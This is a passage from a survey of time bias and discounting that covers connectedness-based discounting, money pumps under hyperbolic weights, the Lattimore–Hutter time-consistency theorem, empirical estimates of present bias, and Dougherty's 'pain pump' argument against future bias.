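Discounting is a strange remedy for this alienation, though. A utilitarian who gave extra weight to people with similar beliefs and values would still have to abandon her own projects whenever their interests required it, and she would be unfair to everyone else. Permission to treat her own projects as special would help. Whether a sacrifice is alienating also depends on the concern it serves. Podgorski imagines that he will one day love competitive underwater hockey, which now strikes him as pointless, but will still love philosophy. It might be alienating to make sacrifices now for the hockey, but not for the philosophy. So Fernando might give less weight to his later wish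 about the money without giving less weight to the pain he will feel when he is old.

### Jekyll, Hyde and an operation

Podgorski uses another case to test whether pain matters less when a disconnected self will feel it. Next week, Jekyll must take a pill and stay conscious through a very painful operation. The pill will take away his memories and greatly change his personality for a day, and then both will gradually return. The operation will last one hour if he has it before he takes the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working.

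Podgorski thinks Jekyll should clearly choose the shorter operation. But the discount that would justify refusing the Cure would favor the longer one. At less than a twelfth of the usual weight, two hours of pain under the pill would count for less than ten minutes of pain before the pill. People who would refuse the Cure but still choose the shorter operation therefore need another explanation for refusing the Cure.

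A defender of discounting could answer that Jekyll's memories must survive somewhere in his brain, since they come back. Jekyll may then be more closely related to himself under the pill than a patient is to herself after the Cure. This is a fair difference, but removing it doesn't seem to make the pain matter much less. McMahan imagines that a process will erase all his memories, beliefs, desires and dispositions while his brain stays conscious, and that someone will torture him immediately afterwards. He thinks it would be rational to fear the torture. In *The Ethics of Killing* he already accepted that someone in the early stages of dementia can rationally care about the pain she will suffer in the late stages, when she will be completely separated psychologically from her present self.

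McMahan explains the fear of torture by a third relation, continuity of consciousness. He thinks it can justify concern about extreme suffering in the immediate future, but much less concern, if any, about pleasures or more distant events. This would limit the damage to his theory, but it is hard to see why distance should still matter. No connections to the original person remain either ten minutes or ten years after the erasure, so if he should worry less about torture in ten years, the loss of connections can't be the reason.

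### Connections that fade at different rates

Even if people should discount according to connectedness, this would not always favour the near future. Podgorski gives the example of a new college student who expects to go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her present views. She may have more in common with herself in ten years than in two, so on this theory she should care less about the nearer self. Some people's connections to their future selves may hardly weaken for decades, while someone with Alzheimer's disease loses them quickly.

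Arif Ahmed, whose argument Podgorski discusses, found a problem even when connectedness falls steadily. Some connections last much longer than others. People forget what they had for lunch long before their characters change. The short-lived connections disappear first and leave the durable ones, so total connectedness falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Ahmed compares this to a lump of fast-decaying polonium and slow-decaying uranium.

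In his example, which he admits is unrealistic, a person loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining character traits each day. If both kinds of connection matter equally, her weight for a pleasure d days away is

w(d) = ½ × 0.5^d + ½ × 0.8^d

| Days from now | Memories left | Traits left | Weight | Share of the previous day's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | – |
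| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.65 | 65% |
| 2 | 25% | 64% | 0.45 | 68% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 51% | 0.32 | 72% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 11% | 0.05 | 80% |

The last column would be constant if she discounted exponentially. Instead, a pleasure loses 35% of its value to her when it is delayed from today until tomorrow, but only 20% when it is delayed from the ninth day to the tenth. If continuity also counts, the decline slows down even more, because part of the weight never shrinks while she remains continuous with her present self.

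She may therefore change her mind. Offered 7 units of pleasure in two days or 10 in three, she prefers the 10. Two days later she has new memories and measures her connections from that day. The 10 units, still a day away, are now worth only 6.5 to her, so she prefers the 7 she can have immediately. Only a constant discount rate rules out such reversals, as the next section explains. Ahmed concludes that Parfit's argument can at best support discounting that leaves people exploitable. Pettigrew denies that this would make them irrational.

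One objection is that people don't know how fast their memories and traits will fade, so they could reasonably assume that their connections will decline at a constant rate overall. Ahmed replies that they need to know only that some kinds of connection last longer than others, and everyone knows that. Podgorski thinks the mathematics is unnecessary, since nobody had any reason to expect connectedness to fall at a constant rate. If two people are losing connections equally fast and one of them develops Alzheimer's, at least one of their rates must change. Podgorski's objection is simpler, but Ahmed's calculation applies even to someone whose mind changes in a perfectly regular way.

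### Treating nearer selves like friends

LSE's *Should We Delay Gratification?* describes another defence of near bias, by Dale Dorsey. People usually have stronger moral reasons to help those they have close bonds with, such as friends and children. Similarly, what someone owes herself might depend on her bonds with herself at different times. For some people these bonds would favour the near future, though for others they could favour another period of life.

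Podgorski doubts that the usual reasons for partiality carry over to one's near-future self. People may owe their parents special concern in return for raising them, but next week's self has done nothing for today's. Friends have shared experiences and made implicit promises to each other, but whatever someone has shared with herself next week, she has also shared with herself in thirty years. Friends can also give each other things that strangers can't, but it's unclear what a person could give only to her near-future self. In any case, near bias covers ordinary pleasures that anyone could provide.

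Dorsey has an answer that doesn't depend on any of these reasons. He thinks that caring deeply about someone can itself justify giving that person's interests more weight, and near bias suggests that people do care more about their nearer selves. Podgorski replies that if caring only means giving someone's interests more weight, it can't justify doing so. Otherwise anyone who favoured people with green eyes would be justified just because she favoured them. If caring means something more like love, it may well justify partiality, but wanting a pleasure this week instead of next year is poor evidence that someone loves this week's self more.

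*Time Bias and Altruism* (2025) argues that people who heavily discount their own future face moral pressure to give long-term savings to charity, whether or not near bias is rational. It assumes a limit on how far people may favour their own present interests over the present interests of strangers. Suppose the limit is ten to one, and someone gives her interests in thirty years a twentieth of the weight of her present ones. A stranger's present interests then deserve at least a tenth of the weight of her own present interests, so they should come before her interests in thirty years. She could reply that the permission to favour oneself covers one's whole life equally, but she would then be treating her distant future as more important than her own preferences imply.

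## When discounting makes plans inconsistent

A person who discounts her future may make a plan and then abandon it when the time comes, even though she has learned nothing new. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example. On Monday a woman knows that she will have to choose between a reward of 16 on Tuesday and a reward of 30 on Wednesday. She gives a reward t days away the weight 1/(1 + t), so a reward tomorrow counts half as much as one today, and a reward the day after tomorrow counts a third as much.

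| Day | Value of 16 on Tuesday | Value of 30 on Wednesday | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 16 × 1/2 = 8 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 on Wednesday |
| Tuesday | 16 × 1 = 16 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 | 16 on Tuesday |

The wait from Tuesday to Wednesday is always one day, but on Monday she reduces the weight of a reward by a third for that day (from 1/2 to 1/3), and on Tuesday she reduces it by half (from 1 to 1/2). Her discounting is hyperbolic, which means that the discount rate falls as the delay grows, and 1/(1 + t) is the simplest formula of this type. If she discounted exponentially, every day of delay would multiply the weight by the same factor, g. She would compare 16g with 30g² on Monday, and 16 with 30g on Tuesday. She would rank the rewards the same way on both days, because Monday's values are Tuesday's multiplied by g.

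Callender applies the same hyperbolic weights to an unpleasant job, cleaning the gutters. Doing it today seems twice as bad as doing it tomorrow, but doing it in 365 days seems only 1.003 times as bad as doing it in 366. A year ahead, a homeowner would need almost no incentive to agree to the earlier date. When that date arrives, he would accept nearly twice as much work tomorrow to avoid doing the job today.

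### Paying to switch and switch back

A trader who knows the woman's weights can make money from her. Suppose she starts with a right to the 16 on Tuesday. On Monday the trader offers her the 30 on Wednesday instead, for an immediate fee of 1. She accepts, because 10 − 1 is more than 8. On Tuesday the trader offers her 16 at once in exchange for Wednesday's 30, for a fee of 0.5. She accepts, because 16 − 0.5 is more than 15. She now has the 16 she started with and has paid 1.5 in fees. On both days, she prefers keeping the original 16 without fees to this outcome.

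Philosophers call this a money pump, and it makes her exploitable. Whether that makes her irrational is a question for a later section. Podgorski, who describes a similar pair of trades, points out that her weights on Monday aren't enough for the pump to work. She must also apply the same discount function on Tuesday, as stationarity requires. If she had become more patient overnight and took only a third off the value of a reward one day away, Wednesday's 30 would be worth 20 to her on Tuesday. She would keep it, and the trader would collect only one fee.

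### Which weights keep plans consistent

Strotz concluded that someone who keeps re-evaluating a plan will go on confirming it only if she discounts exponentially. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) proves a more general result that also covers agents whose discounting changes as they age.

In their model time moves in steps. Let d(k, t) be the weight that the agent gives at step k to a reward at step t. At every step, the agent works out which plan has the highest weighted total of rewards from then on. The weights are time-consistent if, in every possible environment, the agent's earlier and later weights pick out the same plan. Lattimore and Hutter proved that this is true exactly when, for each step k, there is a positive number a(k) such that

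d(k, t) = a(k) × d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

In other words, each later set of weights is a rescaling of the first.

It is easy to see that rescaling is enough. If every weight grows or shrinks by the same factor, so does the value of every plan, and the best plan is still the best. The proof that nothing else will do uses a choice between two rewards:

1. Take any two steps, t₁ and t₂, that come no earlier than k. Offer the agent either a reward r₁ at t₁ or a reward r₂ at t₂.
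2. Choose the sizes of the rewards so that the agent's weights at step 1 make them equally good. Then r₁ × d(1, t₁) = r₂ × d(1, t₂).
3. The weights at step k must also make them equally good. Otherwise, slightly increasing the reward that had become worse would make the agent plan to take it at step 1 and change its mind at step k.
4. So the ratio between the weights of t₁ and t₂ is the same at step k as at step 1.
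5. This holds for every pair of steps, so all the weights must have changed by the same factor.

The woman's weights fail this test. Between Monday and Tuesday, her weight for Tuesday doubles, from 1/2 to 1, while her weight for Wednesday rises by only 50%, from 1/3 to 1/2.

Strotz's result follows if we add stationarity, which means that the weight depends only on the delay. Then d(k, t) = w(t − k), where w is the discount function. A reward that is n steps away at step 2 was n + 1 steps away at step 1, so the theorem requires that w(n) = a(2) × w(n + 1) for every n. Each weight is therefore the same fraction of the one before. Call this fraction g. Since w(0) is 1, w(1) is g, w(2) is g², and in general w(n) = gⁿ. Exponential discounting is therefore the only stationary discounting that meets the theorem's condition.

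### Weights that belong to dates

Without stationarity, many other patterns are consistent. Lattimore and Hutter's example is an agent that cares equally about every reward up to a fixed date and not at all about anything later. Its weights stay at 1 and then drop to 0, rather than falling exponentially. But a reward on a particular date has the same weight whenever the agent considers it, so its plans never change. An agent that always cares about only the next ten days can change its plans, because each morning a day that had no weight the night before counts in full.

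Hyperbolic weights can be consistent in the same way. Suppose the woman kept counting days from Monday after Monday had passed. On Tuesday she would still give Tuesday's reward a weight of 1/2 and Wednesday's a weight of 1/3, and she would wait for the 30. Callender credits this point to several economists, including Eric Rasmusen, who distinguished his rate of time preference for the year 2058, when he would be 70, from his rate for "21 years from the present". If he decides now to discount the 2040s more steeply than the 2030s and sticks to it, he will never have to revise a plan. Such preferences are uncentered, like Garfield's dislike of pain on Mondays. Plans become inconsistent when the discount rate varies with a date's distance from the present rather than with the date itself.

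### An agent that never collects its reward

Inconsistency can leave an agent worse off even when no trader exploits it. Lattimore and Hutter imagine an agent that can collect a reward only once. At each step, it can collect now or move on to a slightly larger reward. The reward is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one move, 3/4 after two, 4/5 after three, and so on.

Suppose the agent gives full weight to the current step and the next one, and no weight to anything later. At the start it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on, intending to collect the 2/3. At the next step it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again. The gain from waiting shrinks (it is less than 0.0001 after 99 moves) but never reaches zero, so the agent postpones forever and receives nothing, although it could have had 1/2 immediately. Looking further ahead doesn't help, because an agent that gave equal weight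 to the next thousand steps would always plan to collect at the last of them, and so would never collect.

An exponential agent with a factor of 0.9 does much better:

| Moves before collecting | Reward | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6 |
| 2 | 3/4 | 0.81 × 3/4 = 0.6075 |
| 3 | 4/5 | 0.729 × 4/5 = 0.583 |

The agent plans to collect after two moves, and it does. At that point it can take 0.75 immediately or wait one step for 0.8, which it discounts to 0.72.

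Lattimore and Hutter admit that the two-step agent is an extreme case. Many game-playing programs have the same kind of moving horizon because they search a fixed number of moves ahead. They rarely get into serious trouble, presumably because there are few games in which a player can keep gaining a little more by waiting. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that small inconsistencies do little damage. The most an agent can lose by changing its plans, measured by its initial weights, depends on the total difference between the sets of weights it uses over time. Rounding errors in exponential weights are therefore harmless, and so is ignoring rewards so distant that their weights were already close to zero.

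### Naive, sophisticated and resolute planners

The two-step agent never takes into account that it will change its mind. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, define this policy and two alternatives:

- A *naive* agent makes the best plan by its current weights and takes the first step, without considering whether it will follow the rest of the plan.
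- A *sophisticated* agent predicts what it will actually do later and chooses the best action given that prediction.
- A *resolute* agent makes the best plan by its weights at the start and carries it out, even if its later weights favour something else.

They compare the three in an example about a gym. Buying a membership has a value of −1. The next day the agent can go home or exercise, which has a value of −16 that day and 30 the day after. The weights are again 1/(1 + t). At the start, buying and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, buying and then going home is worth −1, and not buying is worth 0. Once the agent is at the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, while going home is worth 0.

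| Agent | What it does | Value by its weights at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Buys a membership, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Doesn't buy a membership | 0 |
| Resolute | Buys a membership and exercises | 1 |

All three would behave alike if they discounted exponentially. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, once they are at the gym, exercising is worth 11, so each would buy the membership and use it.

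The naive agent does worst here, judged by the weights it starts with. It is also the only one that would pay both of the trader's fees. A sophisticated woman would refuse Monday's offer because she would expect to swap back on Tuesday. A resolute one would pay the first fee and then keep her 30. But the sophisticated agent at the gym also does worse than it could. It does nothing because it can't trust itself to carry out the better plan.

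It can sometimes solve this problem by making a commitment. If it agrees at the start to forfeit 2 for going home, exercising will be the better option at the gym (−1 against −2), so it will exercise and never incur the penalty. Miller and Yampolskiy give the example of someone who keeps putting off cleaning his room and promises his roommate $1,000 if he hasn't done it by tomorrow. An agent that could rewrite its own weights might instead tie them permanently to today's date, which would make it resolute (a later section discusses such agents).

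The resolute agent does best by the weights it started with, but at the gym it has to act against the preferences it has at that moment. It also has to remember when it started. Skalse and Abate show that what a resolute agent does in a given situation can depend on when it gets there, whereas naive and sophisticated agents never need to know this.

Sophistication would also solve the problem for Lattimore and Hutter's two-step agent, though it isn't obvious which reward the agent would get. The agent should wait if it expects to collect at the next step, and collect now if it expects to move on then. So it could consistently follow a policy of collecting at every odd-numbered step, which would give it 1/2, or at every even-numbered step, which would give it 2/3. Since the agent acts first at step 1, it might choose the policy that gives it 2/3. But game theory has no settled way to choose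 between such policies in general, and Lattimore and Hutter see this as another reason to prefer weights that are consistent from the start.

### How present-biased are people?

Economists usually use a quasi-hyperbolic model to measure how far people depart from exponential discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t periods away has a weight of β × gᵗ. If β is 1, the discounting is exponential. If β is less than 1, every future reward loses extra value because it isn't immediate, which is what economists mean by present bias.

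*Quasi-Hyperbolic Present Bias* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2021) combined 81 estimates of β from 62 papers. The average was 0.82 for money and 0.66 for other rewards, such as food, effort and health. Researchers seem to have reported present bias selectively, and correcting for this raised the figure for money to 0.87. Someone with that β and no other discounting would take $100 today over anything less than about $115 next month. But if she were choosing between $100 in twelve months and any larger amount in thirteen, she would choose the larger amount.

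The estimates behind these averages vary widely. Of the estimates for money, 57% showed present bias, 36% showed no significant bias and 7% showed the opposite. Some of the more careful experiments, which controlled for distrust of the experimenter and the trouble of collecting a later payment, found no present bias about money. This may be because people don't consume money when they receive it. A payment today might buy dinner next week, so choices about payments may be poor evidence of when people want the dinner. But only 13 of the 81 estimates were for rewards other than money, so the lower figure of 0.66 is less certain.

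Imai, Rutter and Camerer reached a similar conclusion in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation using Convex Time Budgets* (2021). They covered only experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date. Across 220 estimates from 28 articles, people were present-biased on average, and there was modest selective reporting. The type of reward affected the estimates most, but its effect was smaller after they corrected for selective reporting.

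The pattern extends beyond a few rich countries. Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, gave 13,629 people in 61 countries a series of hypothetical choices. Americans, for instance, began by choosing between $500 now and $550 in a year. The researchers looked for five departures from the standard economic model, including present bias, and 54% of participants showed at least one. All five appeared in every country, and differences between countries explained only 8% of the variation in present bias.

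The most common departure, which 40.1% of participants showed, was discounting gains more steeply than losses. A person can do that without ever changing her mind, so the 54% figure doesn't show how many people reverse their plans. Impatience is also different from inconsistency. Someone who always takes the money as soon as she can is impatient, but her choices are consistent. Discounting was steeper in countries with very high inflation, but participants there were less likely to show present bias.

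### Watching people change their minds

Most of these experiments have a more basic limitation. They ask all their questions on one day, and then infer from the answers what people would do later. This inference needs an extra assumption, as we can see by separating three properties that a person's choice between two rewards might have:

- *Constant discounting*: the choice stays the same if both rewards move later by the same amount.
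- *Stationarity*: the choice stays the same if both rewards and the present all move later together.
- *Time consistency*: the choice stays the same if the present moves later and the rewards keep their dates.

Any two of these imply the third. For example, someone with constant discounting and stationarity must be time-consistent, because moving only the present later is equivalent to moving the present and both rewards later and then moving the rewards back. (Callender and the economist Yoram Halevy call constant discounting "stationarity" and stationarity "time invariance".) A questionnaire given on a single day can test only for constant discounting. A person who fails that test might still keep to all her plans if her discounting changes with the date in the right way.

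Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, tested time consistency and constant discounting separately and found that subjects often had one without the other. At least half of his subjects were time-consistent, but only three-quarters of those discounted constantly. About half of the inconsistent subjects also discounted constantly. A test on a single day would therefore have misclassified about a quarter of the consistent subjects and half of the inconsistent ones.

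In 2009, Harrison, Lau and Yoo gave 413 adults in Denmark a series of choices between earlier and later payments of real money, and in 2010 they gave 182 of them the same kinds of choices again. They reported the results in *Constant Discounting, Temporal Instability, and Dynamic Inconsistency in Denmark* (2024), using a statistical model that allowed for people who declined to take part or dropped out. The average β in 2009 was 1.002, so there was no sign of present bias. But the average discount rate fell from 10.9% a year in 2009 to 7.5% in 2010, and the researchers rejected both stationarity and time consistency for the population.

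Someone with those average rates who valued every krone equally would have planned in 2009 to take 3,000 kroner in 2010 rather than 3,270 in 2011. When 2010 came, she would have chosen to wait. This is the opposite of the familiar reversal, in which someone plans to wait but then gives in to temptation.

Casari and Dragone (2015) also followed people over several dates, asking for their plans and then recording what they did. Reversals were widespread, but neither exponential nor hyperbolic discounting could explain the pattern. Many participants also wanted to keep their options open. This makes sense for someone who expects to learn something, but it would be odd for a sophisticated hyperbolic discounter, who often benefits from closing options off.

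New information complicates any study of this kind. A person who orders a salad in advance and asks for a pizza on the day may just be hungrier than she expected. According to *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency*, when people can learn something between the two choices, revisions seldom prove inconsistency. Under one common assumption about preferences, revisions prove it only if the later ranking of some pair of options is *always* the reverse of the earlier one, which researchers rarely observe. So people certainly change their plans, but the evidence doesn't show how often they do so merely because time has passed.

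### Is exponential discounting neutral?

Callender argues that economists who accept exponential discounting are closer to the neutralists than they seem. His starting point is what happens to Strotz's formula when the weights are exponential:

V(now) = Σ g^(t − now) × u(t) = g^(−now) × Σ gᵗ × u(t)

The factor g^(−now) is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect which option is best. Exponential discounters measure delays from the present, but their ranking of future rewards doesn't depend on when the present is.

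Callender connects this with two ideas that philosophers often treat as one. Adam Smith's impartial spectator ignores the difference between present and future, whereas Rawls wrote that it doesn't matter whether something is earlier or later. Callender reads the first idea, neutrality about the present, as time consistency, and the second, neutrality about calendar dates, as stationarity. Together these imply constant discounting, which is exponential given the rest of standard decision theory. An exponential discounter may take a small reward now over a larger one next week, but she must make the same choice when both are delayed by a year.

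This is a weaker neutrality than most neutralists want. With a discount factor of 0.9 a year, a pain seven years away counts for less than half as much as the same pain today, which Sidgwick would not have accepted. Callender acknowledges that a stricter neutrality, which also ignored the length of the delay, would rule out discounting entirely. An exponential discounter also ranks future rewards exactly as someone with an uncentered preference for earlier dates would. If Garfield needs a reason to care whether a pain falls on a Monday, she seems to need one to care whether it comes early or late.

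If we extend the formula to the past, weights that shrink by a tenth with each year of delay must grow as we go back, so a pain ten years ago would count almost three times as much as one today. Hardly anyone feels that way. We could instead let the weights fall in both directions from the present, but their peak would then move as time passed, changing how we rank past and future experiences. Callender concludes that no one can discount the past in a time-consistent way.

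His standard is stricter than Lattimore and Hutter's, whose theorem applies only to comparisons between future rewards. By their definition, a future-biased person can be time-consistent, as long as she discounts the future exponentially and her past pains and pleasures don't affect her choices.

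## How future bias can change what a person does

The woman who switched between Tuesday's reward and Wednesday's lost money because she could act on each day's preference. Future bias looks harmless by comparison. A patient may wish he had suffered for ten hours yesterday instead of having an hour of suffering ahead, but he can't bring that about. Podgorski quotes Dan Moller, who wrote in 2002 that the bias is "essentially a matter of our attitudes and not our actions", because people can only make practical choices about the present and the future.

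*Preferring Pains to be Past* (2007), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, draws the stronger conclusion that if no possible choice could reveal the preference, it is hard to see what the preference is beyond a feeling of relief. Parfit used the letter to a dying friend to answer this kind of doubt, but the letter shows only that people can have such preferences, not that the preferences ever affect what they do.

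If future bias never changes what a person does, the patient's change of mind between Monday and Wednesday may not matter much. In *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, Dougherty (2011) suggests that inconsistent preferences are a defect because they cause trouble when people act on them. Future bias seems not to cause such trouble. Dougherty imagines Alfred, who is trapped at a concert of experimental violin music that lasts exactly 54 minutes. Alfred wishes it were over, but he can only grit his teeth. Dougherty then describes a patient whose future bias does change what she does and leaves her in more pain.

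### The pain pump

The patient enters hospital on Monday and learns that she will have one of two courses of operations, with an equal chance of each:

- *Early course*: four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and another hour on Thursday.
- *Late course*: three hours of painful surgery, all on Thursday.

Any operation will give her amnesia for several days, so on Wednesday she won't remember whether she had one on Tuesday. She always knows the date from a calendar by her bed.

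Dougherty's patient is future-biased and also risk-averse, which means she dislikes a large gap between the good and bad outcomes of a gamble. Suppose a lottery ticket has an equal chance of paying $20 or nothing. A risk-averse person would rather have one with an equal chance of paying $11 or $9, although both tickets are worth $10 on average. The patient is "robustly" risk-averse, so she would accept at least a slightly lower average in return for any reduction in the gap, however small. She might swap the original ticket for one that pays $10.90 or $8.90, giving up ten cents on average.

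On Monday she is offered a pill, which works only if she takes it that day. If she is on the early course, it will shorten her pain on Thursday by 29 minutes. If she is on the late course, it will lengthen it by 31 minutes. Both courses are still ahead of her, so all the pain counts in full:

| Choice on Monday | Pain on early course | Pain on late course | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pill | 300 minutes | 180 minutes | 240 | 120 |
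| Monday's pill | 271 minutes | 211 minutes | 241 | 60 |

The pill halves the gap and adds one minute to the average. Dougherty supposes that she finds this worthwhile. The argument doesn't depend on the increase being a full minute, because if she would accept only one extra second, a different pill could add one second.

On Wednesday she wakes up not knowing whether she had the four-hour operation the day before. To keep the numbers simple, suppose she gives past pain no weight, so she cares only about Thursday. Because she took Monday's pill, she has 31 minutes of pain ahead of her if she is on the early course and 211 if she is on the late course. The late course is now the worse outcome for her, though on Monday the early course was.

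A second pill, which works only if she takes it on Wednesday, will lengthen Thursday's pain by 30 minutes on the early course and shorten it by 30 minutes on the late course.

| Choice on Wednesday | Pain ahead on early course | Pain ahead on late course | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No second pill | 31 minutes | 211 minutes | 121 | 180 |
| Wednesday's pill | 61 minutes | 181 minutes | 121 | 120 |

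This time the insurance is free, so she takes it. The two pills together change her pain as follows:

| | Monday's pill | Wednesday's pill | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early course | −29 | +30 | +1 |
| Late course | +31 | −30 | +1 |

Whichever course she is on, she will suffer for one more minute on Thursday and gain nothing. Dougherty calls her a "pain pump", by analogy with a money pump. On both Monday and Wednesday, the extra minute is still in her future, so her future bias does not discount it, and she prefers taking neither pill to taking both.

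This can happen even if she isn't absolutely future-biased. If p is the weight she gives to past pain, Tuesday's operation counts as 240p minutes on Wednesday. After Monday's pill, the second pill will still narrow the gap if p is below five-eighths. A temporally neutral patient would refuse the second pill, because on Wednesday the early course would still be the bad outcome for her and the pill would make it worse.

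### Why foresight doesn't help

A sophisticated planner could outwit the trader in the previous section by foreseeing her own later choice. The same foresight doesn't help Dougherty's patient, even if the hospital tells her about both pills at the start. The table shows her total pain as she sees it on Monday and her remaining pain as she sees it on Wednesday. Each pair lists the early course first.

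| Pills she takes | Monday's view | Gap | Wednesday's view | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 300 or 180 | 120 | 60 or 180 | 120 |
| Only Monday's | 271 or 211 | 60 | 31 or 211 | 180 |
| Only Wednesday's | 330 or 150 | 180 | 90 or 150 | 60 |
| Both | 301 or 181 | 120 | 61 or 181 | 120 |

If she expects on Monday to refuse the second pill, taking the first will reduce the gap from 120 minutes to 60. If she expects to take the second pill, taking the first will reduce the gap from 180 minutes to 120. Either way, Monday's pill narrows the gap by an hour in exchange for one extra minute of expected pain, so taking it is better by her own standards. She might accept more extra pain in one case than in the other, but Dougherty can set the amount at the lower of the two. Taking Wednesday's pill is also better by her standards, because it will narrow the gap by an hour with no extra expected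 pain, whatever she did on Monday.

If she has already taken Monday's pill, her options on Wednesday are to take the second pill or to stop at one, and at that point she prefers to take both. Taking both is worse than taking neither, but that doesn't give her a reason to refuse the second pill, because taking neither is no longer possible. Dougherty compares her to the two people in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if they had both cooperated.

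She could avoid the extra minute if she could bind herself on Monday. Dougherty mentions that she could then make a single decision to refuse both pills. But by her preferences on Monday, it would be even better to take the first pill and bind herself to refuse the second. A resolute planner would follow this plan without having to bind herself.

### Is future bias to blame?

The patient can be exploited only because she is both risk-averse and future-biased. She would not take the first pill if she weren't risk-averse, and she would refuse the second if she weren't future-biased. So even if it is irrational to be exploitable in this way, which a later section considers, it doesn't follow that future bias is irrational. The fault might lie with risk aversion, or only with the combination of the two.

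Dougherty hesitantly blames future bias. He can find only circular reasons for it, such as that a past pain is "over and done with". But he admits that his conclusion is highly counterintuitive, and doubts that any of us could stay neutral as the dentist's drill came closer. He also can't explain why people would find future bias so reasonable if it were a mistake.

He is reluctant to blame risk aversion because few people think it is irrational to buy fire insurance, even though insurers expect to make a profit and customers know that they will lose money on average. One could say that it is reasonable to pay to reduce some risks but not others, but that would require a principle for telling them apart.

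The comparison with insurance is weaker than it looks, because the patient is gambling with pain, not money. Money usually matters more to people the less they have, so losing $200,000 can be more than twice as bad as losing $100,000. This is enough to make insurance worthwhile under standard decision theory, in which people should maximise expected utility (the sum of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability). To get the same result with pain, the patient would have to count a pain as more than twice as bad when it lasts twice as long. For example, if badness were the square of the number of minutes, Monday's pill would reduce her expected badness from 61,200 to 58,981.

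Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan, whose argument Podgorski discusses, think this would be a mistake. In their view, twice as much pain is only twice as bad, and a rational person's preferences should reflect that. If they are right, Dougherty's patient would be irrational even without future bias.

Podgorski makes two replies. The first is that it isn't obvious that rationality requires people to mind pains in exact proportion to how bad they are. The second, more important reply is that the numbers in decision theory may only summarise a person's choices, rather than measure how bad she thinks each outcome is. A woman who thinks two hours of pain is exactly twice as bad as one hour, but who dislikes taking risks, could make the same choices as a woman who thinks it is four times as bad, so the same numbers would describe both. Lara Buchak has also developed a theory that lets people take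 account of risk directly, instead of through the value they give each outcome. These replies show that the patient's risk aversion is consistent with standard decision theory, but not that it is reasonable to accept more expected pain to reduce risk.

Another option is that future bias and risk aversion are each permissible, but not together. Each of the circular preferences about apples, oranges and bananas discussed earlier is likewise harmless until someone combines it with the others. Dougherty acknowledges that this solution would let people keep most of their intuitions, but he thinks it is ad hoc unless someone can explain what is special about this pair.

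Braddon-Mitchell, Latham and Miller, in *Can We Turn People Into Pain Pumps*, answer that Dougherty has already given the explanation. Most people don't see why circular preferences cause trouble until someone shows them a money pump, and Dougherty's pain pump likewise shows them why combining future bias with risk aversion causes trouble. If a money pump counts as an intuitive explanation, so does the pain pump. If neither counts, circular preferences already show that individually harmless preferences can be irrational together even when there is no intuitive explanation of why.

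This is a good reply, but the two cases differ. Someone with circular preferences has a problem as soon as she has to choose a fruit, because for every fruit there is another she likes more. The patient has no such problem on Monday or on Wednesday. Her trouble comes from changing her mind about which course is worse. Her future bias causes this change while her attitude to risk stays the same, and that may be a reason to blame the bias more.

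Future bias also causes trouble with regret, as the next section explains. This may count against it, because calling future bias irrational would deal with both problems at once. Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues point out that this reason is weaker if risk aversion about pain is irrational anyway.

Antti Kauppinen's view suggests another way to prevent the exploitation. According to *Future bias in action*, he thinks future bias is permissible only while it does not influence a person's choices. On Wednesday the patient could then hope that she had already had the long operation, but she would have to count its pain in full when deciding about the pill, and so would refuse it. It is strange, though, that she should insure against a different outcome from the one she hopes to avoid.

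### Who would take both pills?

Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues gave Dougherty's choices to 100 philosophy undergraduates and kept the 75 who answered all the comprehension questions correctly. They expected most students to take each pill. Nearly all the students (92%) preferred the late course at the start, as expected, but they were divided about the pills.

| | Took the second pill | Refused the second pill |
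|---|---|---|
| Took the first pill | 19 (25.3%) | 18 (24.0%) |
| Refused the first pill | 15 (20.0%) | 23 (30.7%) |

About half of the students took the first pill, 45.3% took the second, and a quarter took both. The two choices were not significantly associated. The students did not tend to avoid the combination, as they might have if they had sensed something wrong with it. Neither preference was clearly more harmful than the other, since roughly half of the students who took each pill also took the other.

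Braddon-Mitchell and colleagues conclude that about a quarter of this group could be turned into pain pumps. They treat taking the first pill as a sign of strong risk aversion and taking the second as a sign of future bias. But a future-biased person who doesn't mind risk will be indifferent to the second pill, because it doesn't reduce the pain she expects on Thursday. The study may therefore have missed many future-biased students. In the simpler surveys of unpleasant experiences that the paper lists, usually about 60% to 85% of answers were future-biased.

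The 15 students who refused the first pill but took the second could have been future-biased people who wanted to reduce risk only if doing so had no downside. Others may have been confused, even though they passed the checks. If all 75 students had tossed a coin for each pill, about 19 would have taken both, the same number as actually did. The study shows that some people will make the choices Dougherty describes, but it is weaker evidence that they make them for the reasons he gives.

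### One more shock

*Thank goodness that's Newcomb* (Tarsney 2017) describes a direct choice between more pain in the past and less in the future. The 2007 blog post had already suggested that future bias might show up in an impossible choice involving time travel or divine foreknowledge. Tarsney's case inspired the survey about aliens who offer their captive a last electric shock.

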